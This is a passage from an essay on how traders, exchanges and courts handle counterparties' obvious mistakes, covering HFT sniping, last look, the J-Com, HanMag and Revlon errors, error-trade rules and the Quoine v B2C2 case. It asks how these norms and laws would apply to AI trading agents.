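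The relocations come closer to isolating the effect of relationships than either later event, because the brokers changed while the trading system stayed the same. Hybrid also changed the speed of trading, and the 2020 closure removed a channel of information and certain privileges along with the people.

### From bandits to snipers

In the Milan transcript, the caller could release the Zurich dealer from an old price because there was time to type a few words. Automatic execution left no time for that. In the 1990s, Nasdaq required its dealers to take part in the Small Order Execution System, or SOES, which filled small orders at the dealers' posted prices without asking them first. Nasdaq had intended it for ordinary investors, but it mostly attracted professional day traders, whom the dealers called "SOES bandits".

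*The trading profits of SOES bandits* (Harris and Schultz, 1998) found that the bandits usually bought or sold before most dealers had updated their quotes, then closed the position at a better price on another system. They made little on each trade but traded dozens or hundreds of times a week. They were profitable even though they had less information than the dealers, which suggests that their advantage came from paying closer attention.

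Calling someone a bandit implies a breach of manners, although the bandits were using the system as its rules allowed. Beunza, Hardie and MacKenzie note in *A Price Is A Social Thing* that arbitrage, which exploits price differences between markets, also sometimes conflicts with informal norms of proper conduct. Nasdaq dealers were hardly neutral judges of conduct, since they had a pricing convention of their own that kept customers' costs high.

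The bandits could reasonably argue that a dealer who leaves an old price on display has been careless, and that the fear of losing money to a faster trader gives dealers a good reason to keep prices current. *Market Making with Costly Monitoring* offers some support to both sides. In its model, dealers watch the market imperfectly because watching takes effort, and speculators trade against quotes that have gone stale. The model predicts that bandits make dealers widen their spreads, so ordinary customers pay more. But it also predicts that letting dealers quote for smaller amounts, which leaves less for a bandit to take, would narrow spreads and make prices less accurate. Automatic execution itself could make things better or worse.

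The defense is weaker now that the dealers are machines. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) describes a market in which every firm sees public news at the same instant and reacts equally fast. Suppose there are ten firms, and one of them is displaying a quote when news makes it stale. That firm sends a message to cancel the quote while the other nine send orders to trade against it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and each has the same chance of arriving first, so the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. The other nine times, the firm loses money even though it was neither slow nor careless. It expects these losses, so it quotes a wider spread to cover them, and investors pay that spread.

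Sniping of this kind also does little to make prices accurate, because the firm was already withdrawing the old price. At most, it speeds up the correction by a tiny fraction of a second. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races to trade at or withdraw an old price, using London Stock Exchange records that include messages that arrived too late. For the largest British companies, races happened about once a minute in each stock, typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and made up about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change, but the researchers estimated that the stakes across the world's stock markets came to about $5 billion a year, and that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

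One firm's courtesy would barely help. If one of the nine snipers in the example held back, the quote's chance of survival would rise from 10% to about 11%, and nearly all the profit that firm gave up would go to the other snipers. The caller in Milan was in a different position, because nobody else could have traded on the price Zurich had quoted. An AI agent's restraint is therefore worth much more to a counterparty in a private deal than in a race with many competitors.

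Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed changing the market's design instead. An exchange could collect orders for a fraction of a second and then match them together at one price. Hu and Murphy note that frequent auctions make traders compete on price instead of speed. A firm would then usually have time to cancel a stale quote, even if its rivals weren't courteous.

### Last look

Many banks that trade currencies adopted another protection, called "last look", because they may show prices on many electronic platforms at once and cannot update them all at the same instant. Under last look, a client who accepts a displayed price has only made a request, and the bank has a brief period, often a fraction of a second, to accept or reject it.

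This protects the bank from snipers, but it also gives the bank an advantage over its other clients. Suppose a client asks to buy dollars at 1.4067 francs. If the market rises to 1.4070 while the bank is deciding, the bank can reject the trade and avoid a loss. If the market falls to 1.4064, the bank can accept and keep the gain. A client who has never sniped anyone loses in both cases. In 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays $150 million over its use of last look, which included automatically rejecting trades that would have lost the bank money.

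Central banks and market participants tried to restore some of the old restraint in 2017 by publishing the FX Global Code, a set of voluntary principles. Under the code, dealers should use last look only to check that a request is valid and its price is still current, and they should tell clients how they use it. They should also not trade on what the request has revealed while they are deciding. The dealers whom Knorr Cetina and Bruegger watched had to stand by even a mistaken price for about two seconds, and a caller who felt cheated would know whom to stop calling. But a client whose request is rejected by a machine may not know whether the bank was protecting itself from a sniper or waiting to see which way the market would go.

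## What happens when someone trades by mistake and asks for the money back?

Last look lets a bank back out before a trade is final. Once it is final, a firm that has made a mistake can ask the other side for its money back, appeal to the exchange, or sue. Firms tried all of these after three famous errors, in Tokyo in 2005, Seoul in 2013 and New York in 2020. These cases are closer to the courtesy in question than studies of trading costs are, because firms had to decide whether to keep a windfall from someone else's mistake. But they are famous because they were huge and went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often firms quietly forgive ordinary errors.

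### J-Com: 610,000 shares at ¥1

J-Com, a staffing company, listed its shares in Tokyo on December 8, 2005. At 9:27 that morning, a trader at the broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for ¥610,000 but instead offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 each, more shares than J-Com had. According to the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Concerning The Stock/Convertible Bond Trading System Irregularity* (2005), Mizuho tried several times to cancel the order, but a fault in the exchange's system blocked each attempt while other firms kept buying.

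Nobody bought at ¥1. The order set off an opening trade at ¥672,000, and under the exchange's rules, the unsold remainder then became an offer at ¥572,000, the lowest price allowed that day. Since Mizuho had sold shares that didn't exist, it had to pay ¥912,000 a share to get out of the trades. A firm that had bought at the lower limit therefore made ¥340,000 a share, or about 60%. Mizuho lost about ¥40 billion, then around $340 million.

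On December 13, in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by Kaoru Yosano* (2005), a reporter asked Yosano, the minister for financial services, about the securities firms that had bought the shares for themselves. Yosano said that the trades were legal, but that buying while "fully aware that the order had been placed by mistake" did not look good, and that securities firms should observe "the aesthetics of conduct". The next day, industry sources said that six brokerages would give up ¥16.8 billion, according to The Japan Times' *Brokers pushed to give up Mizuho blunder plunder* (2005).

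The money did not go to Mizuho. In January 2006 the Japan Securities Dealers Association, the brokers' trade body, set up a fund to strengthen the systems that brokers and exchanges share. To protect the industry's reputation, it asked its members to contribute their profits. The fund's founding resolution, *「証券市場基盤整備基金」の設置について* (2006), does not provide for compensating anyone. By February 14, 50 firms had offered ¥20.9 billion, according to the association's *「証券市場基盤整備基金」への拠出について* (2006). UBS offered ¥12 billion of this and Credit Suisse First Boston ¥3.3 billion. The Japan Times' *Brokers to give up J-Com spoils* (2006) noted that individual investors could keep their gains.

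Later that year, Euromoney doubted that many firms had paid. Wright, in *Japan*, inferred from Mizuho's continuing demand for more than ¥40 billion from the exchange that few institutions had felt sorry enough to return their "loot". But payments into the industry fund would not have reduced Mizuho's loss, so the size of its claim is no evidence that firms had kept the money. The association's list doesn't show how much firms paid either, because it records only offers. The best estimate is that firms promised to give up about half of what Mizuho lost. Finextra's *Securities firms give up Mizuho windfalls* cites a Financial Times report that about 98 investors had profited and that the missing ¥19 billion showed many of them were resisting government pressure. Some of those investors were individuals, whom the association had not asked to pay.

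This forbearance was odd because the firms gave up a lawful gain only after a minister had shamed them, and the counterparty who had made the mistake got nothing back. It fits Bicchieri's account of norms in one respect, because the firms acted once they had been reminded what others expected of them. Fear for their reputations cannot easily explain everything, since the association's list does not name 24 of the 50 firms, and so nearly half gave up money without public credit. They may still have worried about what the association and its other members would think.

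Mizuho recovered some money from the exchange instead. It sued for ¥41.5 billion, and in 2009 a Tokyo court awarded it ¥10.7 billion, about a quarter. The court held Mizuho partly responsible for its own error, according to The Peninsula's *Japan court fines Tokyo bourse over $400m bank blunder* (2013). The award became final in 2015, when the Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015).

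### HanMag: 143 seconds

HanMag, a small Korean securities firm, used automatic software to trade options on the KOSPI 200, an index of Korean shares. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Before the market opened on December 12, 2013, an employee of the software's supplier had to enter the number of days left divided by 365 as part of an interest-rate setting, but entered the number divided by zero instead.

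The software normally calculated a maximum price for buying and a minimum price for selling. Without those limits, it followed the latest trades and the best quotes from other firms. The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* gives the example of an option that HanMag could have sold for 32.5 points or bought for 34.55. Its software offered to sell the option for 0.51 and to buy it for 62.65. By the time HanMag shut the system down, 143 seconds after the first bad order, it had made about 39,000 losing trades and lost 46.2 billion won (more than $40 million).

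HanMag asked the Korea Exchange to withhold the payments, but the exchange paid the counterparties the next day from a fund that all its members contributed to. HanMag then appealed to the other firms directly. Most of them returned their gains, but Cassia Capital, a foreign hedge fund, kept the roughly 36 billion won it had made, which was nearly four-fifths of the total.

The theory of repeated games offers an explanation. The Korean firms would keep dealing with each other in the same market, and HanMag's managers could appeal to them as colleagues, while Cassia had less to gain from their goodwill. But Cassia also had far more money at stake than anyone else, and a Korean firm with 36 billion won to lose might have refused too. Being foreign does not fully explain the refusal, since the foreign banks in Tokyo made the largest offers after J-Com. Those banks had local subsidiaries that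 needed to stay on good terms with a minister.

HanMag went bankrupt in 2015. Its trustee, the Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation, sued Cassia for 10 billion won and lost in the Supreme Court in April 2023. Under Korean law, a party can generally cancel a contract it made by mistake, unless it was grossly negligent. Even then, it can cancel if the other side knew about the mistake and exploited it. In *2017다227264 부당이득금* (2023), the Supreme Court of Korea therefore had to decide whether HanMag had been grossly negligent and what Cassia had known.

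The court agreed with the lower court that HanMag had been grossly negligent. HanMag had a duty to check its quotes before sending them, and it had let an outside supplier's employee, who was not licensed for the work, enter figures that determined the quotes.

To show that Cassia knew of the mistake, the trustee argued that about 100 of Cassia's orders were "predatory", because their prices were so low that only a counterparty in error would accept them. The court found that Cassia had placed many of its orders before the market opened, and had probably placed the rest with an algorithm like HanMag's. Cassia had also quoted in the same way for some time before and after that day. Many of the trades were at prices near the options' expected value, so HanMag's error might not have caused them. Cassia said that its orders were part of a strategy for limiting losses when prices moved sharply.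 The court held that an unusual price does not by itself prove that the other side knowingly exploited a mistake, and that judges should also consider how the market sets its prices, what traders usually do there, and which side quoted first.

Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake and cases such as *Quoine v B2C2*, a program that places the same orders every day and notices nothing is legally safer than a trader who spots the error and then buys. An AI agent that can recognize a mistake may be closer to the trader, which would make its trades harder to defend.

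### Citibank and Revlon's lenders

The third mistake was a payment rather than a trade. Citibank handled payments on a large loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. On August 11, 2020, it meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them almost $900 million, mostly its own money. That was enough to repay the whole loan three years early. A contractor's employee had to tick three boxes in the payment software to keep the principal inside the bank, but ticked only one. Two other people then approved the payment.

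Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received a little under $400 million returned it, but ten investment managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused. Revlon was in serious trouble, and its loan was trading at roughly 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. The lenders who returned the money were left holding that debt instead of cash, so they gave up almost $300 million at market prices. The managers who refused were investing other people's money, which limited how generous they could be. Some lenders were already fighting Revlon over a refinancing, so there was little goodwill.

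Citibank sued, and in February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for the managers. Under a New York rule called discharge for value, a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt can keep it if they did not know of the mistake and did nothing to cause it. The lenders had received exactly what Revlon owed them. Furman thought they could reasonably believe Revlon had repaid the loan, since it would have seemed almost irrational to suppose that a bank like Citibank had made a $900 million mistake. Staff at one firm joked in messages about whoever had made the error, but only after Citibank had asked for the money back, which supported the view that they had not known before.

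A federal appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022 for two reasons. First, a careful lender would have asked questions, because Revlon had given no notice that it would repay early and appeared unable to. One phone call to Citibank would have exposed the mistake. Second, the loan was not due until 2023, and the New York rule protects only creditors who are entitled to the money when it arrives.

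The lenders who had returned the money looked foolish for 19 months, until the appeals court decided that the others had no right to keep it. It is hard to know how far courtesy motivated the lenders who returned it, because any who expected to lose in court also had a selfish reason, which was to avoid the legal fees.

Within months of the 2021 ruling that lenders need not return the money, and before the appeal was decided, lawyers began adding "erroneous payment" clauses to loan contracts. The American loan market's trade association also published model wording. These clauses made returning a mistaken payment a written duty, where it had been a matter of judgment and goodwill. Under a typical clause, a lender must return the payment within a day or two of the agent bank's request and gives up the discharge-for-value defense. The lender must also tell the agent bank if a payment arrives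 without notice or differs from the amount in the notice. If the lender does not return the money, the agent bank can usually take over part of its loan.

### How exchanges decide which trades to cancel

Exchanges had already written down much of what dealers once settled by phone. An error-trade rule states when a mistaken trade may be cancelled or repriced. It has to set a price test, a deadline and a remedy, and name someone to apply them.

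American stock exchanges try to stop most errors before they become trades. During regular hours, moving price limits block trades at prices too far from a stock's average over the previous five minutes. The limit is usually 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. Exchange officials mainly review trades made when those limits were not in force, such as in the early morning. They compare the price with a reference price, normally that of the last trade before the error. If they find that a trade was clearly erroneous, they cancel it.

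Options and futures exchanges more often reprice a mistaken trade. Suppose a professional trader pays $6 for an American stock option worth $4. Under the options exchanges' common rules, this is an obvious error because the price is more than 40 cents from the option's value. The exchange would usually change the price to $4.30. If the seller were an ordinary customer who had set a minimum price above $4.30, the exchange would cancel the trade instead.

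In Hong Kong, HKEX's *Large-Scale Error Trade Handling Procedures* sets out a separate procedure for errors that involve many trades. It normally applies if an error affects at least 100 trades, 15 types of contract and five counterparties, or at least 500 trades in total, although the exchange can decide otherwise. Once a firm makes a claim, the exchange warns the whole market that it may cancel trades. It then chooses a period and cancels every trade in it beyond the price limit, even those nobody complained about.

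| Market | How far off the price must be | Deadline to ask | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, outside regular hours | 20% up to $25, 10% up to $50, 6% above that | 30 minutes | Cancel |
| US stock options | 25 cents to $2, depending on the option's value | 15 minutes for professionals, 30 for customers | Reprice, or cancel for some customers |
| US futures on CME | Outside a range set for each contract | 8 minutes | Reprice or cancel |
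| Hong Kong futures, large-scale errors | 2% for currencies, 6% for most short-dated stock-index futures | 10 minutes | Cancel |

In each market the exchange decides, since both firms have money at stake and may not know each other's names. Hong Kong's exchange reserves "absolute discretion" over which cases qualify, and firms cannot challenge how it calculates an option's proper price.

Repricing a mistaken trade is better than cancelling it for a counterparty who has already acted on it. In the bond example, cancelling would force a buyer who had already resold the bonds at 101 to find replacements. If the two sides agreed to change the price from 10.1 to 100.7, the resale could stand and the buyer would keep $3,000 for the trouble. Repricing would be a good default for an AI agent in a market without error-trade rules, because it returns nearly all the windfall without exposing the agent's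 principal to a new risk.

Cancelling many trades at once can hurt people who made no mistake. The Asia Business Daily's *630 Billion Won in Canceled Trades* describes how a failure at Blue Ocean, an American overnight trading system, led to the cancellation in 2024 of 630 billion won of Korean investors' trades in American shares. After a cancellation, an investor who sold at a profit and spent the proceeds can end up owning the shares again after their price has fallen.

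### What a right to cancel is worth

A rule that let anyone cancel any trade within ten minutes would give traders a free option. A firm could buy shares, keep them if the price rose, and call the purchase a mistake if it fell.

To see what this is worth, take a stock whose price typically moves by 1% over a 390-minute trading session. Price movements grow with the square root of time, so over ten minutes the typical movement is

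1% × √(10/390) ≈ 0.16%.

If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, and its movements follow a bell curve, the average loss that the buyer avoids by being able to cancel is the typical movement divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 times it:

0.4 × 0.16% ≈ 0.064%.

The right to cancel a $1 million purchase within ten minutes costs the seller about $640 on average. A dealer who gave this right on 1,000 such trades a day would lose about $640,000 a day and would have to quote everyone worse prices to recover it. The right costs more when the deadline is longer or prices are more volatile. With 30 minutes to decide, it costs about $1,100, and on a day when prices move four times as much, the ten-minute version costs about $2,600.

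A price limit removes nearly all of this value. The exchange compares the trade with the market price just before it, so a firm that bought at the market price cannot cancel just because the price fell afterward. A firm that bought 6% too high could cancel, but it would almost never have a reason to keep the trade instead, because the price would have to rise by about 6%, almost 40 times the typical ten-minute movement. A deadline matters too, mainly because other people rely on the trade and because big news can move prices a lot. A fee removes less of the value. Hong Kong charges HK$3,000 (about US$385) per trade, which is less than the $640 that a right to cancel would be worth on a $1 million trade.

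Informal courtesy needs limits for the same reason, although people rarely write them down. Paradigm's definition of a trade error excludes regret after the market has moved, and a dealer who asks for mercy every week will soon stop getting it. An AI agent that forgave anyone who claimed a mistake would be giving away the free option, and another firm's agent could learn to ask after every losing trade. The agent would do better to check whether the price was plainly wrong at the time of the trade and how quickly the other side spoke up. It should also keep a record of who has asked before.

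### Does forgiveness breed carelessness?

A trader who expects to get the money back has less reason to check the order. The three errors did involve carelessness. *Chop off those fat fingers* pointed out that a basic check against the number of J-Com shares in existence would have stopped Mizuho's order. Two weeks after the error, Japan's regulator ordered Mizuho to improve its controls, according to Mizuho Financial Group's *Improvement Measures to Prevent the Placement of Erroneous Orders* (2006). An executive of the Korea Exchange said in 2025 that HanMag's managers had encouraged traders to put profit ahead of the firm's risk rules. HanMag was also one of the few firms without an automatic "kill switch" to stop runaway trading, PostTrade 360 (2025) reported.

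But firms made these mistakes even though they had plenty to lose. In 2001, a UBS trader mixed up the price and the number of shares, and sold 610,000 shares in the advertising company Dentsu for ¥16 each. This did not prompt Mizuho to install the right check, and it later made almost exactly the same mistake. Within weeks of J-Com, a trader at Daiwa Securities clicked past a warning, sold the wrong company's shares and lost ¥500 million. We can't tell from three cases how much more careless traders would be if they expected forgiveness, but the cases suggest that a working check prevents mistakes better than the fear of a large loss does.

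When a counterparty keeps the money, other firms may bear the loss, as they did after HanMag's error. The Korea Exchange claimed 41.1 billion won from the bankrupt firm to cover what it had paid out, but recovered only 3.4 billion, according to BizHankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reported that other firms had lost part of their contributions to the shared fund, while the exchange paid nothing. So most of Cassia's gain came from firms that had done nothing wrong. A small firm that is already short of capital may also risk a disastrous loss, because it cannot lose more than it has. Korea later reduced its reliance on counterparties' goodwill. Since 2016, brokers there have had access to a kill switch, and the exchange can step in after a large error.

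A firm that is forgiven part of a loss can still bear enough of it to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10,000-a-year check would prevent one $909,000 error every 20 years, saving about $45,000 a year. The firm has reason to buy the check if it expects to bear at least 22% of such losses. An agent could therefore return three-quarters of a windfall and the check would still be worth buying, because the firm would bear the remaining quarter. The agent could also return everything and rely on regulators and employers to punish carelessness, as they did at Mizuho and Daiwa. Repricing the option at $4.30 leaves the buyer bearing only 30 cents of a $2 error, or 15%, so that rule also relies partly on such penalties.

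Letting the other side keep everything also creates a bad incentive, because it rewards firms for hunting for mistakes. A firm can leave orders at absurd prices all day and wait for someone else's software to fail, as HanMag's trustee accused Cassia of doing. AI agents could do this in thousands of markets at once with little effort, and careful firms would have to spend more on protection against traps that produce nothing of value.

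## Does the law already forbid exploiting an obvious mistake?

In many legal systems, a buyer who knows that an offer contains a mistake cannot hold the other side to it. A firm that leaves orders at absurd prices in the market to catch other firms' errors may therefore not be able to keep the profits. The rule also protects some people who would otherwise have to rely on courtesy, such as a bond dealer who types 10.1 instead of 101. But it depends on what the buyer knew, which is hard to determine when the buyer is a computer program.

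### Snapping up a mistaken offer

Lawyers call the doctrine unilateral mistake, because only one side is mistaken. The classic English case is *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, from 1939. The sellers of some hare skins meant to quote a price per piece but quoted it per pound. A pound contained about three skins, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The sellers won because the judge decided that, given the earlier negotiations and the usual practice in the trade, the buyer could not reasonably have thought they meant it. Courts speak of a buyer "snapping up" such an offer, but the buyer only has to notice the mistake and silently accept.

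The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out two versions of the doctrine. At common law, a contract is void if one side made a mistake about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew. Judges can infer knowledge from the circumstances, and they treat a party who deliberately avoided finding out as one who knew. In equity, Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known of the mistake but also behaved unconscionably. It is doubtful whether English courts have this second power.

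A human buyer who sees bonds offered at 10.1 and guesses that the dealer meant 101 would therefore probably have no right to the $909,000. Phoning the dealer is polite, and it also avoids a lawsuit.

The doctrine covers only some of the mistakes that the other side notices. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy a farmer's oats after seeing a sample, then refused them when he learned they were new rather than old. The court held that the farmer could stay silent even if he knew that the trainer thought the oats were old. The trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer also knew that the trainer thought it promised old oats.

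An English court applied the same distinction in 2008 to two companies that had settled a claim over a ship's delay. One company's employee had miscalculated the sum due, thinking the ship had finished unloading on October 13 when it had finished on October 24. An employee on the other side noticed and said nothing. The court still upheld the settlement, because the unloading date was a reason for agreeing to it and not one of its terms.

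A dealer who types the wrong price is therefore much better protected than one who types the intended price after misreading the facts. An agent may find it hard to tell these two mistakes apart. If a bond worth 101 is offered at 80, the seller may have mistyped the price or misread the borrower's accounts, and the buyer's agent sees the same offer either way.

### A duty to ask

American procurement officials have a stricter duty in sealed bidding, in which companies submit secret prices that the government then opens in public. *14.407-1 General* (2026), part of the federal purchasing rules, requires the official in charge of a purchase to examine all the opened bids for mistakes. An official who has reason to suspect a mistake must ask the bidder to verify the bid and must say what looks wrong.

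The rule currently has two numbers because the government is rewriting its purchasing rules. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the duty but moves it to 14.304-1. The Department of Homeland Security's *FAR Class Deviation 26-06* requires the department's purchasing staff to follow the new text instead of the old. The government formally proposed a revision of this part of the rules in September 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

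Suppose a contractor means to bid $1,010,000 but writes $101,000, and its rivals bid $1,050,000 and $1,100,000. The official reviewing the bids should tell the contractor that its bid is low enough to suggest an error. If the contractor confirms $101,000, the official must consider the bid as it stands. If the contractor replies that it misplaced the decimal point, and this is obvious from the bid itself, the official can correct the bid.

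When a mistake is less obvious, the contractor must prove both the mistake and the price it intended with clear and convincing evidence, such as its original worksheets. Without this requirement, a contractor that had bid too low could look at its rivals' prices and invent an error. A contractor that offers no evidence is usually held to its bid. The official can still refuse a bid if the price is so far out of line that accepting it would be unfair to the contractor or its rivals.

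A private buyer's AI agent could follow the same procedure by pointing out the suspected mistake and accepting the price only if the seller confirms it. This causes little trouble in a negotiation that lasts for days, when nobody has yet relied on the deal. It would rarely work in a fast public market, where another buyer would take the offer before the seller could reply.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

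Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, which means keeping buy and sell orders on display so that other people can trade. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders. The program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the existing ones gradually ran out.

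By April 19 so few orders were left that the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Some of it came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When there were too few orders, B2C2's software used a fallback price that Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm, had programmed in advance. That price was 10 bitcoins per ether, while the market price was about 0.04.

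B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins in 13 trades, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoins at the market price. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning. Quoine reversed them that day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". A statement on its website said that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it. A properly adopted error-trade rule might have settled the dispute. Without one, Quoine had to argue that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake.

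Quoine asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on the floor of the exchange just before the trades. It argued that B2C2 would then have realized that nobody would knowingly pay 10 bitcoins for something worth 0.04. Four of the five judges rejected this approach as "wholly artificial". They refused to give the parties "another last look", because the parties had chosen to trade through software, knowing that nobody would review each trade, and had not bargained for a right to check the results.

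The majority asked instead what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always responded to the same input in the same way, so the judges could trace its behavior back to his choices. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. They would also have counted anything that he, or anyone else running the software, learned before the trades. Under this approach, a firm could not escape the doctrine altogether by automating its trading.

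The trial judge found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had reduced it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, and saw no real possibility that anyone would trade at it. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake, since both programs had worked as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not malfunction, but that was not a mistake about the terms of the trades.

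The trades were therefore binding, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. But the price of bitcoin had risen so much by the time of the trial that the judge refused to make Quoine return the bitcoins, leaving B2C2 to seek damages instead.

Lord Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, disagreed. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6:15 on the morning after the trades, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of the answer. Mance objected to asking whether Boonen had believed in advance that any trade at the fallback price would be a mistake, because that left out the state of the market when the trades took place. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and did not think that people who used them had agreed to accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

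Mance thought it unconscionable to keep the bitcoins once the error was obvious, since an honorable trader would expect to give up such a windfall. His view would turn the courtesy into a legal duty. His test comes closer to how most people would judge the case, but it works best when reversing a trade hurts nobody. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before Quoine acted. B2C2 did not argue that this prevented a reversal, so Mance did not have to decide what a firm should do after reselling its windfall. If an automated buyer can resell bonds within a second of buying them through a typo, that question will come up often.

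### When the software can tell

The majority's approach leaves a gap for simple programs. If such a program buys anything priced below its estimate of value, its owner may keep a windfall that a trader who noticed the error might have to give up, as long as nobody designed the program or left it running to exploit mistakes. Korea's Supreme Court reached a similar result in the HanMag case.

An AI agent that understands context does not clearly fit either category. The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The analysis that follows therefore extrapolates from cases about people and simpler software.

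Suppose an agent sees the bonds offered at 10.1, records in its log that the dealer probably meant 101, and buys them. A court could treat the agent like an employee. In the ship case, the company knew of the mistake because one of its employees had noticed it. If a firm also knows whatever its agent has worked out, the log entry is close to an admission that the firm knew the price was a mistake. The firm would reply that software doesn't know things as a person does, and that nobody at the firm had seen the offer.

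The programmer test would fit such an agent poorly. The people who trained the language model were not thinking about this bond, and the manager who told the agent to buy cheaply may never have considered typing errors. Under the test, the firm could keep the money even though its records showed that its agent had recognized the mistake, and a court would probably be reluctant to allow that.

Courts might not need to decide whether software can know things. In *Quoine*, the majority counted what people learned while the software was running, up to the moment of the contract. A manager who reads a log entry showing that the agent noticed a mistake, and leaves the agent running unchanged, would have much more trouble defending the next windfall. A firm that turned off the logs to avoid finding out might be guilty of willful blindness. The hardest case is the first windfall, when only the agent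 had noticed the mistake.

Logs are also imperfect evidence. An agent might recognize a mistake without recording it, or describe a genuine bargain as suspicious. If a log entry can cost a firm $909,000, the firm has a reason to prefer an agent that records less. A rule based on what the firm should have known would weaken that incentive.

### Rules for automated contracts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) included such a rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can use in their own legislation. The Model Law covers non-deterministic systems, which would include agents built on language models. Under Article 7, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed to attribute them differently. A firm cannot disown what its agent did just because the result was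 unexpected.

Article 8 gives that firm some protection, although it is optional for countries that adopt the Model Law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an action by the firm's system if the firm could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it. The firm does not have to show that the mistake concerned a term of the contract or that the other side behaved unconscionably.

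Article 8 is about unexpected actions by machines, so it might help a dealer whose pricing software offered bonds at 10.1 because of a corrupted data feed. A dealer who typed 10.1 by hand would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. HanMag's error, a bad setting that its software then acted on, falls between the two cases.

The table applies the three approaches to the trades on Quoine's exchange.

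| Approach | What would release the buyers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in *Quoine* | A mistake about a term, which B2C2's programmer or operator knew or should have known about and meant to exploit | Trades stand |
| Lord Mance | A fundamental error that any reasonable trader would have recognized on learning the circumstances | Trades reversed |
| UNCITRAL's Article 8 | An action that the buyers could not reasonably have expected, if B2C2 knew or should have known this | Unclear |

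Article 8 does not specify when the other side must have known, so the result under it is unclear. B2C2 did not know at the time of the trades but knew the next morning. The same uncertainty would affect an AI agent's owner. A court might expect the owner to know what the agent had already worked out, or it might decide that the owner could not be expected to review every trade.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, expect such legislation to take time. Working with UNCITRAL, they are drafting terms for the European Law Institute that businesses could put in their own contracts, or that trading platforms could put in their rules. The Institute had not yet approved the draft of May 28, 2026. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

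- an action outside the limits or purposes that the contract sets for the system;
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected from that system;
- an action that departs from the limits or goals that the user gave the system.

The choice of definition could decide who pays for a typing error. Suppose an employee enters 10.1 instead of 101 as the lowest price a selling agent may accept, and the agent then sells at 10.1. The third definition doesn't help the seller, because the agent stayed within its user's limits. If the contract restricts agents to prices within 5% of the market, the sale is unexpected under the first definition and probably under the second. But under another draft term, each firm promises that its agent's settings match the contract, so the seller may have broken that promise.

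Firms that regularly trade with each other could use such terms to agree in advance on how to treat mistakes, as lenders did when they added clauses about erroneous payments. The firms would no longer have to guess whether the other side's agent had learned the courtesy.

### What stays lawful

Small errors mostly fall outside these rules. If the dealer means to offer the bonds at 101 but types 100.5, the buyer saves $5,000. The price is plausible, so the dealer would struggle to prove that the buyer knew it was wrong. An agent that has studied thousands of the dealer's quotes might spot the error when a person could not. If the law counts what the agent noticed as the owner's knowledge, the owner may have to give up gains that the owner of a less perceptive agent could keep.

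A claim of mistake would probably also fail against sniping. A dealer whose quote is a second out of date intended that price but did not know the market had moved. A better-informed trader can generally take advantage of this legally, just as the farmer could keep quiet about the oats.

A supplier that accepts a terrible price because it is desperate for cash usually hasn't made a mistake. Singapore's courts can set aside some deals that exploit a weakness, but the weaker party must show that it was poor and ignorant, or had another infirmity that acutely impaired its ability to protect its own interests. If it does, the other side must prove that the deal was fair. A company with lawyers would rarely qualify just because it was short of cash.

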